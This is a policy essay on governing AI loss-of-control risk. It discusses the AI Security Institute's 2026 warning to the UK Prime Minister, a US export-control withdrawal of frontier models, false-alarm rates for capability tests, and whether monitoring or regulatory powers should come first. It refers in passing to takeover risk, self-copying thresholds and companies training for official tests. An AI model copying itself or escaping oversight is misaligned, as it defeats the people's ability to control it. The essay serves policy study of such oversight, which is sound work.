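In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI directors de Zoete and Burnikell warned on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the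 institute also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

The next day, the Prime Minister read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee. He also cited recent conversations with the heads of AI laboratories, some of whom wanted governments to intervene. According to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

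The attack figures are the most concrete evidence, but they mainly concern people using AI as a weapon, and they depend on how many victims report an attack and recognize AI's part in it. The laboratory heads know more than anyone about unreleased models, but they have commercial interests in what governments do. AISI's warning bears most directly on loss of control. It is an expert judgment and was not triggered by an indicator passing a threshold the government had set beforehand. That allowed AISI to combine many kinds of evidence, but it also means that nobody can say in advance what would make AISI withdraw or strengthen the warning.

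As a way of getting a warning to someone with authority, the letter worked very well. Whittlestone and Clark had worried in 2021 that a measurement body might have no real connection to decision-makers, and here the head of government responded within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI with Burnham as its chair. It also set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

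- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Companies do not yet have to do anything differently. The Prime Minister asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 in 2027. If the compact took a year to agree, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time at METR's latest rate. The statement's firmest measures concern cyberattacks, and include a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

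### The American withdrawal order

The US government took much stronger action in June, before either of these warnings. According to Lawfare's October analysis of American model licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A government can therefore take a frontier model off the market quickly if it already has a suitable legal power.

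It is much harder to judge whether this was a good response to a capability warning. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and officials can use them without publishing a test result or announcing a threshold in advance. The order alone therefore does not show which capability worried the government, how strong the evidence was, or what had changed by the restoration 19 days later. Anthropic may have fixed a problem, officials may have decided the alarm was false, or the two sides may have reached a deal. Unless officials explain such an order, other developers cannot learn from it which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

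Withdrawing a model from customers does not necessarily stop its developer from using it internally, so an order meant to reduce takeover risk would also have to cover internal use.

A working system would need both good information and the power to restrict a model. Britain had a well-informed institute that could warn the Prime Minister but had no power to restrict models. The American government had that power, but Mehta notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has no mandate to collect reports of AI incidents.

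### How often an alarm would be false

Dangerous shifts are probably uncommon, so even a fairly good test will produce many false alarms. Suppose that at any given review there is a 10% chance that a dangerous shift has occurred. The test raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where there has been a shift and in 20% of those where there has not. These are the results to expect from 1,000 such reviews:

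| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous shift | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No dangerous shift | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms (31%) are true, so a minister who assumes every alarm is real will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The test is still informative, because the probability of danger triples after an alarm and falls below 3% without one.

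If the errors were independent, four reviews a year would produce at least one false alarm in about 59% of the years in which nothing dangerous happened. After a few years of this, people could easily start to ignore the alarms.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would confirm 64 of the 80 true alarms and repeat only 36 of the 180 false ones, so an alarm raised by both tests would be true 64% of the time. The second team should start immediately, because the measured capability would almost double by the next quarterly test.

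A government can have good reason to act before it is sure of a danger. If the chance of danger is 31%, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than about 3.3 times its cost. When the possible harm is a takeover, this easily justifies requiring a company to keep better logs or restrict an agent's network access for a month. A long halt to all frontier development costs far more and would need stronger evidence or a very high estimate of the harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority. That is a good argument for spending on preparation, but it is not enough to decide which restrictions are worthwhile.

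The first response to an alarm should therefore impose little burden and be easy to reverse, with more burdensome measures to follow if other tests confirm the alarm. Governments should also record the reason for every alarm and check later whether the alarm was correct. Without these checks, they cannot replace the 20% false-alarm rate assumed in this example with a measured one.

### Monitoring first or powers first

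The case for building up monitoring before regulating is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, including five times in 2026. If a government had written the company's 2023 threshold for self-copying into law, it might have spent years enforcing a threshold that the company soon considered too low. Detailed rules can also lead companies to train for the official test. Legislators could learn from monitoring which measurements are worth using.

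Regulation could also make monitoring harder. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A company may be less willing to reveal problems to an institute that could use them to block a release.

Supporters of stronger powers reply that warnings alone achieve little. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down by itself may lose ground to less careful rivals, and even accurate voluntary warnings cannot solve that problem. Anthropic gives this competitive pressure as its reason for separating its own plans from the stricter safeguards it recommends to everyone. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

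Timing is the strongest argument for having powers ready. Suppose a legislature starts work only when the alarm sounds and needs two years to pass a law. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. For the law to pass before horizons reached a danger line of 160 hours, the alarm would have had to sound at about an hour and a half, a level that models passed in 2025. Waiting for the alarm before legislating is reasonable only if progress is much slower than METR's latest trend, or the danger line is much higher than 160 hours.

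Legislators can deal with much of the uncertainty by putting the powers in law and leaving the thresholds to a regulator that can update them. The law could allow the regulator to inspect internal models, demand incident reports and order temporary restrictions, without fixing the number of hours or the benchmark that would trigger each step. The regulator would then depend less on companies' willingness to share information. Crisis exercises would also help officials learn the basics before a real emergency. IST ran two simulated loss-of-control crises and found a large gap in participants' understanding of the consequences.

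Officials can use flexible powers arbitrarily, and an unexplained order can look arbitrary even when they had good reasons for it. Mehta borrows a partial remedy, guided discretion, from banking. The regulator publishes an indicator and must respond publicly when it rises, but still makes the final decision on how strict the controls should be. This would make it harder to ignore a warning quietly or to restrict a model without saying why. Some evidence would have to stay secret, so a court or a parliamentary committee would need to see it in private.
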